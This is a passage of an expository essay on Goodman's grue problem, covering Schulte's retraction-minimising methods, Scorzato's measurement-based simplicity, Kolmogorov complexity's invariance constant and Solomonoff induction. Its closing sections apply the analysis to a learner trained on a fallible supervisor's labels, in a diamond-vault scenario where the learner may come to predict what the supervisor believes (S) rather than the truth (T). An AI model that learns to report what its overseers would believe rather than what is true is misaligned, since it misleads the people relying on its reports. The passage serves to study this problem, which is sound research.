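
- It must be reliable, which means that it eventually settles on the true hypothesis, whichever one that is.
- It must not waste time. No other reliable method may settle on the truth at least as early in every case and earlier in some.
- Among reliable methods, it must keep the largest number of retractions that could ever be necessary as low as possible.

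Suppose Anna conjectures green until she sees a blue emerald, while Ben starts with grue(3). The first four emeralds are green and the fifth is blue.

| Emerald | Anna's conjecture | Ben's conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Green | Grue(3) |
| 1: green | Green | Grue(3) |
| 2: green | Green | Grue(3) |
| 3: green | Green | Green (first change) |
| 4: green | Green | Green |
| 5: blue | Grue(5) (first change) | Grue(5) (second change) |

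Anna never has to change her mind more than once, because a first blue emerald at step *n* leaves grue(*n*) as the only possibility. Ben might have to change twice. If he keeps seeing green emeralds, he must eventually switch to green, or he will be wrong forever if all emeralds are green. The next emerald may then be blue, which forces a second change. Moving from grue(3) to grue(7) first would only add another change. A more cautious investigator could say nothing for the first ten emeralds and then conjecture green. That method also needs at most one change, but it fails the requirement about time, since Anna never reaches the truth later and sometimes reaches it earlier. Schulte proves that Anna's method is the only one that meets all three requirements.

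The comparison concerns the worst case. If the third emerald had been blue, Ben would have been right from the start and Anna would have changed her mind once. So the result does not make green more probable than grue(3).

Translating the example into grue and bleen doesn't change how many times Anna and Ben change their minds. With step 3 as the critical time, the five emeralds are grue, grue, bleen, bleen and grue. Anna's first conjecture becomes "the first two are grue and the rest are bleen", and Ben's becomes "all are grue", but both change their minds at the same steps as before. The number of changes depends only on which observations would refute or establish which hypotheses, and a correct translation preserves those relations. Green differs from its rivals because no finite number of emeralds can establish it, whereas *n* emeralds are enough to establish grue(*n*).

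Schulte's own variations show that this difference comes from the list of alternatives. *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* (Schulte 2001) considers a list that stops at grue(*m*). An investigator who starts with grue(*m*) then needs at most one change, the same as one who starts with green, because if the *m*th emerald turns out to be green, no rival to green is left. If green and a single grue hypothesis are the only candidates, an investigator who waits until the critical time never has to retract, but takes longer to reach an answer. Starting with green is strictly better on the endless list because that list has no last grue hypothesis to start with.

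David Chart built a list of predicates that reverses the result in favour of grue. It includes what Schulte calls "gruegr" predicates, for emeralds that are green up to some step, blue for a while and green ever after. A simple list of this type shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose everyone knows that the first two emeralds are green, and that from the third onwards they are either all green, all blue, or blue for a while and then green for good. After two green emeralds, Ben conjectures grue(3), which here means blue from the third onwards. If a green emerald turns up at step 3 or later, he knows that the rest will be green too, so he changes his mind at most once. Anna conjectures green. If the third emerald is blue, she must drop that conjecture, and if the emeralds stay blue, she must eventually settle on grue(3). A later green emerald may then force her to change her mind a second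 time.

In the language of grue and bleen, the new list allows emeralds to be all grue or to switch once from grue to bleen. It has the same form as Schulte's original list, with the words exchanged. So whether the method favours green or grue depends on whether the list is one that a speaker of our language or a grue speaker would naturally write down.

Schulte, in *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, accepts Chart's construction as correct and takes it to prove that the method has no bias towards green. He thinks it was a mistake to look for a relation between evidence and hypothesis alone, because the best conjecture also depends on the alternatives. These alternatives serve as the fourth item that Titelbaum said favouring would need. Schulte says he chose his because they appear in Goodman's writings. He leaves open what should make an inquirer take a hypothesis seriously, but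 mentions simplicity as one candidate.

### Simplicity and direct measurement

Scorzato argues that we can define simplicity without fixing a language if we take account of what an observer can measure. He starts with an example similar to Lewis's F. A physicist could combine all the laws of a theory into one symbol, Ξ, and write the theory as Ξ = 0, which is very short and logically equivalent to the original. Scorzato objects that nobody can measure Ξ directly with the precision that the original theory allows for its own quantities.

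He relies on a postulate about measurement that restricts Gärdenfors's convexity to small regions. A single direct measurement gives a central value and one convex range of error around it. For example, one thermometer reading can give 20 ± 1 °C, but never "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C".

Suppose that *t* is midnight, and that someone examines an emerald for the first time at about then, with a colorimeter and a slightly inaccurate clock. In terms of green and blue, the result is a single box on a graph of colour against time, showing green within a few minutes of midnight. In terms of grue and bleen, the box splits in two, because the stone is grue if it was examined before midnight and bleen if it was examined after. By Scorzato's postulate, the observer has worked out grue from a colour and a time, not measured it directly. If the observer insisted on treating grue as directly measured,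 they would have to report one large range covering both grue and bleen, which is less precise.

For Scorzato, a model consists of its assumptions, the results that follow from them, and a set of basic quantities that it treats as directly measurable to a stated precision. Two formulations are equivalent only if they agree in their logic and also allow the same measurements with the same precision. He then defines the epistemic complexity of a model *M* as

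C(*M*) = the minimum length of the assumptions of *M*′, over all formulations *M*′ equivalent to *M*

The definition adapts Kolmogorov complexity, which measures length on a fixed machine and does not account for measurement. The minimum length is not trivial, because Ξ = 0 is no longer an equivalent formulation. A grue theory must include the steps for deriving grue from colour and date, so it is longer than the green theory. Scientists can discard a model if another is at least as simple and accurate, and clearly better in one of those respects.

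Long after *t*, missing records make "grue" hard to apply. A green emerald in a drawer is grue if someone first saw it before *t* and bleen otherwise, but nobody can tell which if the date wasn't recorded. Scorzato draws a parallel with a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its believers must assume that people rarely lie, except for those who say they have lived in Bielefeld. They could hide the exception by calling everyone else "Ξ-people" and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use that word throughout history and science, they would need every survey on any subject to have asked whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld.

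Under the proposal, an observer must have instruments, know how precise they are, and have a record of whatever the theory's basic quantities require. Observers must also agree on how to read a result, even if it is only a 0 or a 1 on a display. Scorzato grants that no neutral set of observations underlies these requirements. The claim that a quantity is directly measurable is one of the model's assumptions, and scientists can test it only together with the rest. He offers a description of how scientists choose theories, and says that nobody has published a counterexample since he first proposed it in 2013. He does not try to show that simple theories will keep succeeding.

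As a description of scientific practice, the proposal has an advantage over entrenchment, because a new instrument can give scientists a new basic quantity at once. But whether it favours green depends on facts about instruments. Every emerald measured so far was measured well before *t*, when the error box is in one piece in either language. The box splits only around *t*, and to say that it will split in grue terms, we have to predict that colorimeters will still respond to wavelength then. That prediction is the same kind of induction as the one about emeralds.

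The split can also go the other way, for an observer whose only access to colour is a sealed device that prints "grue" or "bleen". If the device prints "grue" at about midnight and the observer's clock is slightly inaccurate, the result is one box in grue terms but two in green terms (green before midnight or blue after it). For this observer, green is the derived quantity, and the theory that all emeralds are green needs the longer statement. Scorzato would reply that what we can measure is a fact about our situation and hard to change, whereas anyone can invent a word. People have colorimeters that work without a calendar, but no device that detects grue without one. On his definition, though, an observer with different instruments could correctly find a different theory simpler.

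## Kolmogorov complexity and its constant

Scorzato's measure of simplicity adapts Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. The length depends on the programming language, so choosing a language raises the same problem as choosing primitive words, but here a theorem limits how much the choice can matter.

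### The shortest program

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses two numbers of a thousand digits each to explain why an object's length is a poor guide to its complexity. One number consists entirely of 9s, so "a thousand 9s" describes it completely. The other is random. "A random thousand-digit number" is also a short description, but it fits a vast range of numbers and so doesn't identify this one. For most random numbers, no complete description is much shorter than the number itself.

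Kolmogorov complexity makes this precise by using programs as descriptions. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, in which a fixed table of rules reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine if its input begins with a description of the one to imitate. We choose one universal machine, *U*, as the reference machine, and write both programs and outputs as strings of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is then

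K(*x*) = the length in bits of the shortest program *p* for which *U*(*p*) = *x*

A short loop that prints "9" a thousand times shows that K is low for the first number. The loop's length is only an upper bound on K, since a shorter program might exist, and no algorithm can compute K for every string.

### The invariance theorem

Let K₁ and K₂ be the complexities that two universal machines assign. The invariance theorem states that there is a number *c*, the invariance constant, such that for every string *x*

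|K₁(*x*) − K₂(*x*)| ≤ *c*

The value of *c* depends on the two machines but not on *x*.

The proof takes a few lines. Because machine 1 is universal, some string *i* makes it behave like machine 2. If we feed it *i* followed by any program for machine 2, it produces what machine 2 would have produced. In programmers' terms, *i* is an interpreter. Now let *p* be the shortest program for *x* on machine 2, so that its length is K₂(*x*). Then *i* followed by *p* is a program for *x* on machine 1, and the shortest such program can't be longer than this one:

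K₁(*x*) ≤ length of *i* + K₂(*x*)

The same argument works with the machines exchanged, using an interpreter *j* that runs on machine 2. The constant *c* is the length of the longer interpreter. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, builds the interpreter so that it marks its own end, because otherwise machine 1 could not detect where *i* stops and *p* begins.

Goodman's speakers are in a similar position. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen can define green once and then use the word freely. The definition serves as the interpreter, and its length stays the same however much the speaker says about green things.

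### When a ranking survives a change of machine

The theorem limits how far the complexity of one string can move. A learner that prefers simpler rules depends on a comparison between two, and a comparison can reverse even when neither complexity moves very far. Suppose that *c* = 5:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| String *a* | 10 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
| String *b* | 9 bits | 8 bits | 1 bit |

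Both changes are within the limit of 5. Yet *b* is simpler on machine 1 and *a* is simpler on machine 2.

Larger gaps can reverse too. If machine 1 gives two strings 20 and 11 bits, machine 2 could give them 15 and 16. A gap of 10 bits could shrink to a tie, and only a gap of more than 10 is sure to survive. In general, suppose that *x* is more complex than *y* on machine 1 by more than 2*c*. Changing machines can lower the complexity of *x* by at most *c* and raise that of *y* by at most *c*, so

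K₂(*x*) ≥ K₁(*x*) − *c* > K₁(*y*) + *c* ≥ K₂(*y*)

and *x* is still the more complex of the two. If the interpreters differ in length, the gap only has to exceed their combined length, which may be less than 2*c*.

If a learner gives each string the weight 2^(−K), a gap of *g* bits becomes prior odds of 2^*g* to 1 in favour of the simpler string. (Solomonoff's prior adds up the weights of all the programs that produce a string, but this changes the result by no more than a constant factor.) In the table, the odds are 2 to 1 for *b* on machine 1 and 4 to 1 for *a* on machine 2. In the example with 20 and 11 bits, odds of 512 to 1 for one string become odds of 2 to 1 for the other. A constant of only 5 bits can therefore change the odds by a factor of up to 2^10, or 1,024.

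### A machine on which grue is simpler

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers someone who has seen a long run of zeros and has to predict the next digit. Whether Kolmogorov complexity favours another zero depends on the choice of universal machine. In Python, a two-line loop prints zeros for ever. Neth's program for printing ten zeros and then ones for ever also has to count, and takes six lines, though Neth doesn't claim that either program is the shortest possible. If the comparison held in every language, it would also answer Goodman, because we can write 0 for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one. But Neth points out that on some "gruesome" universal machines, the string that switches to ones is the simpler of the two.

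Suppose people will examine ten emeralds before *t* and 990 afterwards. One such machine, the gruesome machine, runs its input as an ordinary reference machine would, but flips every digit after the tenth before printing the result, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. It is still universal, because we can get any string out of it by giving it the ordinary machine's program for the flipped version of that string. The final step then flips the digits back.

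Suppose for illustration that the ordinary machine needs 20 bits for a thousand zeros and 45 bits for ten zeros followed by 990 ones. The gruesome machine turns each of these strings into the other, so its figures are the same with the rows exchanged:

| String | Hypothesis | Ordinary machine | Gruesome machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 zeros | All the emeralds are green | 20 bits | 45 bits |
| 10 zeros, then 990 ones | All the emeralds are grue | 45 bits | 20 bits |

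A learner that uses the ordinary machine starts with odds of 2^25 to 1, or about 34 million to 1, in favour of green, and one that uses the gruesome machine starts with the same odds in favour of grue. Observing ten green emeralds doesn't change either learner's odds.

The invariance theorem cannot guarantee green's advantage here, whatever the actual figures are. Let *c* be the length of the shortest routine that makes the ordinary machine run a program and then flip every digit after the tenth. With this routine in front of its programs, the ordinary machine imitates the gruesome one. The same routine makes the gruesome machine imitate the ordinary one, because flipping the digits twice restores them. So *c* is the length of the interpreter in both directions. Putting the routine in front of the ordinary machine's shortest program for a thousand zeros gives a program for the grue string,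 so on that machine the grue string is at most *c* bits more complex than the green one. The theorem guarantees that both machines rank two strings the same way only when the gap is more than 2*c*.

### Long strings and fixed strings

Whether the constant in Kolmogorov complexity matters depends on whether we choose the machines or the string first, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*. Advocates of Kolmogorov complexity often treat the constant as unimportant because it doesn't grow with the string. If we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer strings, the difference in complexity per digit does approach zero. With a constant of 1,000 bits, the two machines can differ by at most one bit per digit on strings of a thousand digits, and by at most a thousandth of a bit per digit on strings of a million. But if we start with one particular string and then choose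 the machines, the difference can be as large as we like.

An example from Müller shows how large the constant can be. If *s* is a string recording the results of a million coin tosses, an ordinary machine will almost certainly have no program for *s* much shorter than a million bits. A second machine prints *s* if its input is the single digit 0. If the input begins with 1, it ignores that digit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This second machine is universal, and on it the complexity of *s* is one bit. The invariance theorem still holds for the two machines, but with a constant of about a million, because an interpreter for the second machine has to contain *s*.

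Even when the machines are fixed, the result about long strings does little to help us choose between two given hypotheses. Suppose we extend both emerald strings from a thousand digits to a million. Each program will need a slightly larger number for its counter, but the gap between their lengths stays at around 25 bits. Although the gap per digit falls from 0.025 bits to 0.000025, the prior odds depend on the whole gap, so they remain at about 34 million to 1, for green on one machine and for grue on the other.

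### The length of an actual interpreter

The size of the constant depends on how short an interpreter can be. John Tromp designed binary lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, to define Kolmogorov complexity concretely. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) presents very short interpreters for it. The language's universal machine, written in the language itself, is 232 bits (29 bytes) long. The language doesn't need this program to run its own code, but an interpreter for a close variant, such as one with 0 and 1 exchanged in the encoding, should be about as long.

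The interpreter's length also depends on the language it is written in. An entry in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, implements the same universal machine in 650 bytes. That is 5,200 bits, more than twenty times as many.

Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives an interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands and a quite different design from lambda calculus. The interpreter takes 829 bits in a version of binary lambda calculus that reads and writes whole bytes. Anything a Brainfuck program can print can therefore be printed by a program in that version that is at most roughly 829 bits longer. Tromp leaves the interpreter in the other direction as an exercise for the reader. If it were equally long, a ranking of two strings by complexity would be sure to survive the change of language only if the gap between them exceeded 1,658 bits, which corresponds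 to prior odds of about 10^499 to 1.

Simple patterns differ in complexity by much less than that. In binary lambda calculus, Tromp's 55-bit program prints 65,536 ones, and his 167-bit program prints an endless sequence marking which numbers are prime. Both are much shorter than the Brainfuck interpreter. If they are the shortest programs for their outputs, the string of ones is simpler by 112 bits, but the invariance theorem does not rule out the opposite ranking in Brainfuck.

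That reversal is unlikely in practice, however. The constant covers the worst case over all strings, and in any language that people would design for general use, a program that prints a row of ones is probably shorter than one that finds primes. If so, the reason is something those languages have in common, which is not part of the theorem.

### Whether the constant fades in large problems

One reply from computational complexity theory accepts that vocabulary can matter for a prediction about emeralds but treats this as a peculiarity of small problems. Complexity theorists mainly study how quickly a quantity grows as problems get larger. If a language lacks the word "green", each mention of green may need a long phrase, which could make descriptions several times longer. If the language allows definitions, the extra cost is a single definition. For example, a programming language that can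 square numbers but not multiply them loses very little, because

*xy* = [(*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − *y*²] / 2

and a programmer has to write this only once. In either case, the choice of words has almost no effect on whether descriptions grow slowly or explosively as problems get larger.

Differences in expressive power can have a much greater effect. A language that can nest statements to any depth is sometimes exponentially briefer than one that stops at two levels. Someone who had never learned to solve differential equations could use Newton's mechanics only with an enormous table of ready-made solutions, and might reasonably find it no simpler than the ancient astronomers' epicycles. On this view, such a person lacks a mathematical ability, whereas a grue speaker only has an unusual vocabulary. Universal machines do not differ in expressive power, because each can interpret the programs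 of all the others.

This is a good reason not to worry about vocabulary when measuring the length of a whole theory. Suppose a theory of gemstones takes a million bits, and rewriting it with grue and bleen as primitives adds 25 bits, or 0.0025%. But when we compare the theory with a rival that differs only in what it predicts for emeralds first examined after *t*, the million bits they share cancel out. Only the 25 bits remain, so the odds are again 34 million to 1, and the vocabulary determines which theory they favor.

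Growth rates also matter in learning theory, because the number of examples a learner needs rises roughly in proportion to the number of bits needed to name a hypothesis. An extra 25 bits therefore requires only a modest number of extra examples. However, like Akaike's, the standard theorem covers only new cases from the same source as the examples, so it does not cover emeralds first examined after *t*.

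### Natural machines

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that any string, however complex, has a complexity of one bit on some universal machine. They call this a philosophical nuisance that arises only in specially designed cases, and propose using only natural machines, meaning those without extreme built-in biases. Someone could invent a programming language in which the letter *j* stands for a long random string, but when a compiler translates "print *j*" into the computer's basic instructions, those instructions have to contain the whole string unless the inventor has built it into the hardware.

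One proposed test for naturalness is that a machine should have a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. Hutter's "short compiler assumption" is that any two natural systems have short interpreters for each other. Müller's machine with the built-in random string fails the test because its interpreter is about a million bits long.

The gruesome machine can pass this test, which excludes machines that contain a lot of arbitrary information. A preference for grue requires very little, because the machine's interpreter only has to run a program and flip the digits after the tenth, without a long table or hidden data. Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest that a natural machine shouldn't make an intuitively complex string look simple, but ten zeros followed by ones is not intuitively complex.

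What counts as short also matters. A program of 829 bits is tiny by the standards of ordinary software, but 829 bits is an enormous difference in prior odds. A limit on length could guarantee that a 25-bit gap is not reversed only if it kept the two interpreters' total below 25 bits, and even Tromp's universal machine, which he designed to be small, takes 232 bits.

Rathmanner and Hutter also acknowledge that the test requires an agreed reference machine, and that trying to choose the most natural one is circular. They think the choice has little practical effect and expect it to matter only for short data sequences, since predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate. They show that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding Turing machines as strings, and suggest that people may find it easier to agree on a natural encoding, though they admit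 that the core problem remains.

Sterkenburg allows that someone might find a convincing argument that one universal machine is the most natural. But that argument would have to go beyond Solomonoff's theory, which gives no reason to prefer one universal machine over another, and Sterkenburg thinks it would look much like an argument for a particular inductive bias.

### Averaging over machines

Müller tried to average over all machines, giving the natural ones more weight, instead of choosing one. The method relies on some machines being harder to imitate than others. In the coin-tossing example, the machine with the built-in string can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single digit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, a process in which machines imitate each other at random should rarely arrive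 at an unnatural one.

The process feeds random digits to a universal machine, one at a time. After reading each digit, the machine handles the rest of its input as some other machine would. The process takes only steps that lead to another universal machine. If it spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share could serve as the machine's weight in the average.

Müller proves that no such stable shares exist. The proof constructs an endless series of universal machines. The first reads one digit, the second reads two, the third reads three, and so on. Each then turns into the next machine in the series unless all the digits it has just read were zeros, in which case the process leaves the series. The probability of never leaving is

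(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29

So a process that starts on this series has at least a 29% chance of following it forever without returning to any machine it has visited. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

Some smaller collections of machines do have stable shares. In one of Müller's examples, a particular sequence of input digits resets every machine in the collection to the same universal machine, but somebody has to choose that sequence and that machine. Müller also proves that if a collection has stable shares, renaming the outputs of all its machines by any computable one-to-one rule, such as flipping every digit after the tenth, gives a collection with the same shares. Some of these rules give a different collection from the original, so no single collection can be the most natural.

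Renaming can also happen without anyone trying to be perverse. To measure the complexity of a gas's state, a physicist first has to write the state as a string. One physicist might list the particles' positions before their velocities, and another might list the velocities first. Both strings describe the same state, but their complexities can differ, and nothing about the gas determines which complexity is correct.

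Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant will fail. The theorems cover only the averaging method, and the wider conclusion rests on the argument that any other method would also have to deal with renaming. We can make this argument exact for methods that rank machines by how easily they imitate one another. Suppose we flip the digits after the tenth in the output of every universal machine. We get the same set of machines back, and any two machines imitate each other as easily after the flip as before, but the ordinary machine and the gruesome one have changed places. A method that uses only ease of imitation must therefore rank the two equally. Titelbaum's theorem about evidence relies on a similar exchange between predicates.

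A reason to prefer the ordinary machine would have to come from somewhere else, such as what the digits stand for. If an emerald's colour doesn't depend on when somebody first looks at it, then a machine shouldn't treat the eleventh digit differently from the tenth. But that premise is already a claim about unexamined emeralds.

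## Whether more data removes the dependence on language

Defenders of program length have another reply, which does not require a natural machine. They accept that two learners may start from different machines, but argue that the learners' predictions will come to agree if both keep observing the same data. Whether this helps with grue depends on how the learners make predictions and when those predictions come to agree.

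### Predicting with programs

Imagine tossing a coin for each digit of a program and running the result on a universal machine. A particular 20-digit program comes up with probability 2^−20, about one in a million, and each extra digit halves the chance. The Solomonoff prior of a string *x* is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*:

M(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

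The sum skips programs that only add unused digits to the end of a shorter program. After seeing *x*, the learner gives probability M(*x*1)/M(*x*) to the next digit being 1, where *x*1 is *x* followed by a 1. Some programs print *x* and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, and Neth rescales them to add up to one.

We can also write the prior as a mixture, which is a weighted average of hypotheses. Roughly speaking, it includes every hypothesis that a program can express, and hypotheses with shorter programs get more weight. If hypothesis *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and gives the data *x* probability νᵢ(*x*), the mixture gives *x* the probability

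ξ(*x*) = *w*₁ν₁(*x*) + *w*₂ν₂(*x*) + …

The first result behind the reply concerns log loss. A predictor that gave probability *q* to what then happened loses −log₂ *q* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(*x*) is at least *w*ᵢνᵢ(*x*) for every *i*. Taking logarithms gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of hypothesis *i* − log₂ *w*ᵢ

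The mixture's extra loss against any hypothesis in it is therefore at most minus the log of that hypothesis's prior weight, however long the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues note that this holds even if an adversary chooses the data.

The second result concerns two learners with different machines. Because each machine can interpret the other's programs, each prior gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. The priors are said to dominate each other, and neither rules out anything the other allows. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that such priors merge, meaning that as the data accumulate, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. The theorem holds "almost surely", which means that the learners give probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails. But Sterkenburg points out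 that for any two Solomonoff priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

The same theorem shows that if some computable process generates the data, the learner's predictions almost surely converge to the probabilities of that process.

### A learner that starts with grue

Suppose a learner gives "all emeralds are grue" a weight of 2^−10 and "all emeralds are green" a weight of 2^−30. The rest of its weight goes to other hypotheses, each of which is inconsistent with some emerald examined well before *t*. In fact, all emeralds are green.

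| Emeralds | Probability the learner gives to the colours it sees | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All those examined before *t*, taken together | About 2^−10 | Just under 10 bits |
| The first one examined after *t* | About 2^−20 | Just over 20 bits |
| All later ones | 1 | None |

The emeralds seen before *t* rule out every hypothesis except green and grue. Whether the learner sees a hundred of these emeralds or a billion, the odds remain 2^20 (about a million) to one in favour of grue. So the learner is almost certain that the first emerald after *t* will be blue. That emerald is green, which rules out grue, and the learner makes no further mistakes. Its total loss is 30 bits, the maximum that the first result allows.

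Recovery takes a little longer if the hypotheses allow for errors of observation. If both include a 1% chance that an observer misreports the colour, each report of a green emerald after *t* multiplies the odds in favour of green by 99. After three such reports the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and after a fourth the learner favours green by about 92 to 1.

In the version without errors, a second learner with the two weights exchanged would lose exactly 10 bits in all, nearly all of them before *t*. Predicting one emerald at a time, the two learners make identical predictions for all but the first emerald after *t*, where they disagree and each gives its own answer a probability close to 1. Until *t*, anyone who compared only their predictions for the next emerald would think they had already merged. They had not merged by Blackwell and Dubins's measure, because it covers all future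 events.

### Agreement in the long run and the next case

If green is true, the learner loses at most 30 bits in total. It loses at least one bit each time it assigns a probability of 1/2 or less to the colour it then sees, so this can happen at most 30 times. But the limit doesn't determine when these mistakes happen. Suppose the learner also gives a weight of 2^−20 to a version of grue whose critical date is 2060 instead of 2050. It now loses about 10 bits in 2050, predicts correctly for ten years, and loses about 10 more in 2060.

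The bits also don't measure how much harm a mistake does. Rathmanner and Hutter give similar guarantees for other kinds of loss, provided the loss from any one mistake is bounded. They also acknowledge that a bound on the total doesn't show how accurate any particular prediction is.

After *n* ones in a row, the Solomonoff prior assigns the next symbol being zero a probability of 2^(−K(*n*)), up to a constant factor. So the learner gives an exception a higher probability after 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093, because a million is a simpler number. Both probabilities are tiny on an ordinary machine. But K(*n*) depends on the machine, and a machine can have a very short program for the number of emeralds that people will examine before *t*. A learner that uses such a machine will expect an exception at that point.

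Rathmanner and Hutter expect the choice of machine to matter only for short sequences. But Ebtekar and colleagues, who also defend Solomonoff's approach, cite a proof that his priors can take any form on sequences of any chosen finite length, so no length is long enough for every machine. Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the bound on the learner's error as large as we like. Young also studies a learner that spreads its weight over all universal machines and updates those weights on data. This learner is an ordinary Solomonoff learner with a different prior, so somebody still has to choose the initial weights.

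Rathmanner and Hutter propose first giving the learner a great deal of background knowledge, perhaps all of science, so that every new problem comes at the end of a long sequence. Background knowledge can help. In one of their examples, a sequence repeats a single image that takes about a million bits to describe. At the start, the bound on the learner's total error is proportional to those million bits. After the image has appeared once, the bound on future error is very small, because the learner only has to keep copying the image.

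However, the image fits "repeat this for ever" and "repeat this until *t*, then print the negative" equally well. Seeing it shows what the image looks like but doesn't change the odds between these two continuations, which the machine determines. Similarly, a scientific library compiled before *t* can refute many hypotheses about emeralds, but not one that agrees with every book in the library and departs from the usual pattern only afterwards.

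### Priors that a computer can use

This long-run agreement is between priors that no algorithm can compute, so nobody can use them. Solomonoff's defenders answer that a computer can approximate them, for example by searching for short programs for a limited time. Neth argues that this answer conflicts with their appeal to long-run agreement, because computable approximations don't always come to agree.

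The argument starts from a 1963 proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that, for any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence it never learns. At each step, we calculate the predictor's probability that the next digit is 1. We write 1 if that probability is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

For example, if *k* of the first *n* digits are ones, Laplace's rule of succession assigns probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to the next digit being 1.

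| Digits so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Digit we write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The result is 01010…, which is easy to continue. Yet Laplace's rule never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the first *n* digits a probability of at most 2^−*n* and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

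Putnam's construction works for every computable predictor, and the sequence it produces is computable because the predictor is. We could build a larger mixture that includes the missing sequence, but the construction then produces a new sequence that the larger mixture never learns.

A second predictor that gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to the hypothesis that the digits alternate can predict the sequence that Laplace's rule cannot. After a long run of 0101…, it gives a probability close to 1 that the next hundred digits will alternate, while Laplace's rule gives this a probability of about 2^−100. More data of the same kind will never make their predictions agree. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover this pair, because Laplace's rule gives the endless alternating sequence probability zero and the second predictor does not. Neth cites a later theorem by Michael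 Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that a prior in the second predictor's position must give some positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

Neth concludes that Solomonoff's defenders must either keep the priors that merge, which no person or machine can compute, or use computable approximations and lose the guarantee of merging. If they accepted only approximations that agree about what is possible, then by Putnam's proof all of these would rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid. Defenders could also say that their real probabilities are the uncomputable ones and that the approximations are only tools for reporting them, but Neth doubts that any physical agent could have an uncomputable prior.

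The dilemma does not affect the emerald example, because the bound on extra loss holds for any mixture, including a computable mixture of green and grue. But it does mean we cannot promise that a usable learner will eventually find every computable pattern, whichever machine it started from.

Sterkenburg (2026) goes further and questions whether the ideal can guide anyone. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine that runs this predictor first, and then set the time limit so that the search reaches nothing else. The predictor then counts as an approximation to the Solomonoff prior on that machine. So calling a machine-learning method an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal tells us nothing, because the description would fit any other method too. As advice, "approximate the ideal" means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg thinks it is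 more useful to ask what inductive bias a method has and which problems it suits.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite Sterkenburg's criticism and defend a more modest claim. They give the universal machine access to everything the learner's designers can reach, including stored data and existing programming languages. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. This means that no realistic alternative will be much better, though the predictions may still be inaccurate. When the second learner beats the first by 20 bits at *t*, for example, the theorem implies that the difference comes from information the second learner already had, apart from whatever the constant covers. Before *t*, neither learner has observed anything that shows which of them has the right information.

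### The sequence of labels

In the emerald example, the learner observes the colours of the stones, whereas a learner that trains on a supervisor's answers observes questions and labels. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that classification problems can be restated as sequence prediction, so the theorems apply to this case too. They do not discuss fallible supervisors, so what follows is an inference from the theorems, not a published result.

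The theorems show that the learner's predictions converge to those of the process that generates the sequence. Here the sequence consists of labels, and the supervisor generates them. If the training set keeps including cases in which the supervisor is wrong, more data will lead the learner to S.

Suppose that T is simpler in the learner's language, with a weight of 2^−10 against 2^−30 for S. Scenes in which the person watching the vault isn't fooled leave the odds at about a million to one in favour of T. Suppose the training set also includes a scene in which a thief has swapped the diamond for a perfect fake, and the person labels the diamond as present. T gave that label a probability of zero, so this one label eliminates T, just as one green emerald eliminated grue. The theorem by which data corrects a bias towards grue also implies that these labels correct a bias towards the truth.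 A hypothesis on which the labels are true apart from occasional random slips would take longer to lose its lead, but every error would lower its odds by some number of bits.

If the training set has no scenes in which D holds, the learner is like someone examining emeralds before *t*, and its prior decides between T and S. The emerald learner eventually sees the colour of a stone after *t*. But the vault's owner sees a diamond when looking at a perfect fake, so if the owner labels that scene and adds it to the data, the label will again match S. A learner that began by favouring S will therefore never receive the observation that would correct it, unless some labels come from a person who knows about the swap.

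## The truth and the supervisor's answer as a pair like green and grue

If no label will ever correct a learner that starts out favouring S, it matters a lot whether T has a shorter description than S. For yes-or-no questions, T and S are related in the same way as green and grue. In this table, 1 stands for yes, and D is 1 where the two rules disagree.

| Scene in the vault | T | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|
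| Nobody breaks in | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A prankster feeds the camera footage of an empty room | 1 | 1 | 0 |

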